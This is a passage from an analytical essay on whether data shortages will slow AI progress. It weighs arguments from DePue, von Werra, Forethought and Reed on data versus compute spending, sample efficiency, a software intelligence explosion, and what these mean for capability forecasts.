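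Accounting has a partial check because the books have to balance, but balanced books can still be wrong. Data showing how good accountants work would therefore probably help a lot, as DePue says. But his comparison assumes reinforcement learning that covers accounting as fully as it covers code, which would also require checks that detect a model's mistakes. Adam Hunt's tentative impression that language quality has stopped improving is consistent with this. Writing has plenty of examples but no good automatic check, so the data may give a model a good start without giving it a way to keep improving.

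Von Werra goes further and says that language models show no notable signs of generalisation. That seems too strong after ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also lists evidence against it: benchmark scores correlate well even across different subjects. If each skill depended only on its own data, one would expect weaker correlations. But correlated scores can still be uneven. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 percent on programming and 20, 40 and 60 percent on law. The scores correlate perfectly, yet every model is worse at law. Developers may also improve their data in many subjects at once, which could also explain the correlation.

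### What spending shows

DePue estimates that AI companies pay data vendors about $7 billion a year, and he expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which would mean nearly doubling every year. The $7 billion figure probably overstates how much expert work goes into leading models because, as Forethought points out, vendors' revenue includes profit margins, work by non-experts, and sales to customers outside the AI labs.

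The companies spend much more on compute. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts it at tens of billions, compared with billions on outside data. It is tempting to conclude that compute matters more, and a simple model shows when that would follow. Suppose ability depends on compute K and data D as

ability = K^a × D^b

A developer that can buy as much compute and data as it likes at fixed prices should split its budget between them in the ratio a to b. If it follows this rule and spends $30 billion on compute and $1 billion on data, a is 30 times b, so 1 percent more compute helps 30 times as much as 1 percent more data.

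But developers also use compute to produce data. Transformer cites guesses that this takes about 20 percent of their compute. If we count that share as spending on data, the example becomes $24 billion for compute and $7 billion for data, and compute is only about 3.4 times as important. So the answer depends mostly on how we classify the spending.

The assumption of a fixed price is doubtful as well. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies. He told Transformer that his work depends on scarce experts, such as the people best at attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. He said that trying to expand too quickly would "just produce slop". A developer may therefore spend little on data because little good data is for sale, even if more of it would be very valuable.

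Private companies may also refuse to sell their data. Forethought gives the example of three firms that each earn $1 a year from the sandwich trade. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third firm takes $4 of that because it owns the only scarce resource. When all three sell, at least one firm earns $3 or less, so it would do better by holding out. Forethought thinks exclusive deals, in which a model trained on a firm's data is used only by that firm, could often solve this.

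Programming and mathematics currently probably gain most from using compute for checked practice, as long as developers keep finding problems of the right difficulty. In most other desk work, coverage and checking look like the main limits, but current evidence doesn't clearly show which matters more because the same jobs tend to lack both. Better sample efficiency would help everywhere, but nobody knows what it would take to achieve it.

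### Whether AI could find a better learning algorithm

Forethought agrees that automating the economy with today's methods would take a vast amount of data, but it expects AI to find better methods first. In the software intelligence explosion it describes, AI systems take over AI research and each generation improves the next, so progress accelerates even though the supply of chips grows slowly. Eventually the AI systems find a learning algorithm about as efficient as a person's. Transformer reports that Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, holds this view.

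Forethought expects two kinds of data shortage to slow this down. One is a shortage of data better than people can produce. Filtering web text and paying experts can raise the quality of training data only to about the level of the best people. To go further, an AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen, by thinking for longer or by practising on problems with checkable answers. This is possible, because people can often check a solution they couldn't have found, but it is harder than copying experts. On the forum LessWrong, bturtel similarly argues that teaching AI everything people know might be enough for human-level ability, but that going beyond it takes exploration and real feedback. A commenter replied that existing data probably contains many patterns nobody has noticed, so AI could get somewhat beyond people before it needed new observations.

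The other is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Models have learned a lot about the transformer from the millions of posts, tutorials and programs people have written about it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such body of writing will exist, and a few papers won't be enough for a learner that needs many examples. The AI might then be worse than human researchers at using its own invention. It could write a large set of varied examples to teach its successor, but this would take time and compute.

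According to Forethought, these delays lengthen every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. In its example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50 percent longer, they last 6 and 1.5 months. The second step would have to take six times its original length before progress stopped accelerating. But if the steps would originally have taken 4 and 3.5 months, and the first still took 50 percent longer, a delay of just over 70 percent on the second would stop the acceleration. The conclusion is therefore much safer if progress would have accelerated sharply without the delays.

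The weakest part of the argument is the discovery of the efficient algorithm. Humans learn efficiently, so we know it is possible, but not how hard it is to reproduce. Forethought admits it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved. If it doubled every year at the normal pace of research, closing the 165,000-fold gap between V4-Pro's training text and a person's language input would take about 17 years of progress. If it improved by 50% every year, it would take about 30. An explosion that fitted ten years of progress into one would not be enough in either case.

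However, AI might not have to close the whole gap. Models already learn more efficiently from their prompts than from training, as Astra did with the ARC games. Forethought expects this kind of learning to improve enormously, but thinks models would first have to store their thoughts in an internal form richer than words. Generated practice could also reduce the number of real examples a model needs.

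A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that AI may need roughly human sample efficiency before it can start the explosion that is supposed to produce that efficiency, because good judgement about new research ideas has to come from few examples. Forethought answers that people would at first keep doing the work that needs this judgement, and that without people AI could compensate with constant testing and sheer numbers.

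That is plausible for ideas that take little compute to test, but less convincing for improvements that show up only in very large training runs. Forethought says that if progress were half as fast with compute held constant, a lack of compute could well block the explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that the returns to research are about a third as large once compute limits are taken into account, which is too low for progress to accelerate on its own. Compute might therefore be the bottleneck even if data is not.

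Forethought also has to show that an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work on other jobs. It points out that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm, AlphaZero, can learn both games. Transformers were first used for text and later applied to images, sound and robot control.

This is good evidence that one algorithm can learn many things, but not that it can learn all of them from few examples. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, and transformers usually need a lot of data in each new field. Algorithms often become more efficient by building in an assumption about their subject, which may not hold elsewhere. Millidge gives the example of convolutions, network components that assume nearby points are related. This suits images and sound but is much less useful for language. People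 are the best counterexample, since the same brain that evolved for hunting can learn string theory. Forethought suggests looking for an algorithm that transfers between very different digital tasks, then testing it on a few real-world ones, which seems sensible.

### Data that does not exist yet

An efficient algorithm still needs data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would produce about 300 years of experience per job. That seems enough for a learner as efficient as a person to learn most common work. Organising the recordings might take longer than making them, because companies and employees would have to agree to be recorded.

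In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Reed expects that an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre would keep getting better at benchmarks but not much better at anything else. To improve at other things, it would have to work in the real world and collect data there.

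Better sample efficiency doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Reed's example in Transformer is running a company successfully for decades, which four months of recordings can't show. He also thinks AI research depends on skills people haven't written down, from designing experiments to producing chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use the data. Delays like these could stretch an intelligence explosion over several years.

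Forethought partly agrees. It says data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on whether reinforcement learning carries over between tasks, but it did not focus on this phase. Its confident conclusion covers only the period after AI research is largely automated. It would be surprised if data shortages then made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, and it guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within another year.

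### What this means for forecasts

If developers keep finding ways around each limit, the simplest forecast extends the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for the Capabilities Index reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90 percent range of 166 to 176 for the next leading model. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI also examined whether compute, power and data could keep growing at current rates until 2030, and judged that each bottleneck could probably be overcome. It then projected progress in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Results in three of these fields can be checked quickly, with weather forecasts taking only days. Molecular biology is a better test of whether the trend extends to subjects with slow and expensive feedback.

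Someone who agrees with DePue or von Werra should make a separate forecast for each kind of work. An index made of benchmarks with answer keys could keep rising steadily while progress in management or teaching depended on when somebody collected the right data. This matters a lot for the occupational threshold, because a system has to pass in every occupation that counts. Suppose there are 100 such occupations and each has a 95 percent chance of being within AI's reach by some date. If the chances were independent, the probability that all of them were within reach would be

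0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percent. In reality, many jobs share skills, so the probability would be higher. But a forecast for the average job can still be far too early for the last one.

If progress depends on a new method, a trend line is little help in predicting when it will arrive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 percent, Transformer reports. Suppose existing methods would reach general intelligence in five years if nothing is missing, and that if something is missing, researchers have a 10 percent chance of finding it in each year after those five years. There is then an even chance of success within five years. But the average wait is ten years, and there is about a one in four chance that it takes more than 12, so a single predicted date would hide most of the uncertainty.

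A new method might not end the shortage of data either. Some start-ups that want to move beyond language models are building world models, which predict what happens in an environment after an action. Oliver Cameron, who runs one of these start-ups, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly at the stage of GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3. They need far more data to improve, preferably first-person video of everyday tasks, so companies are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.
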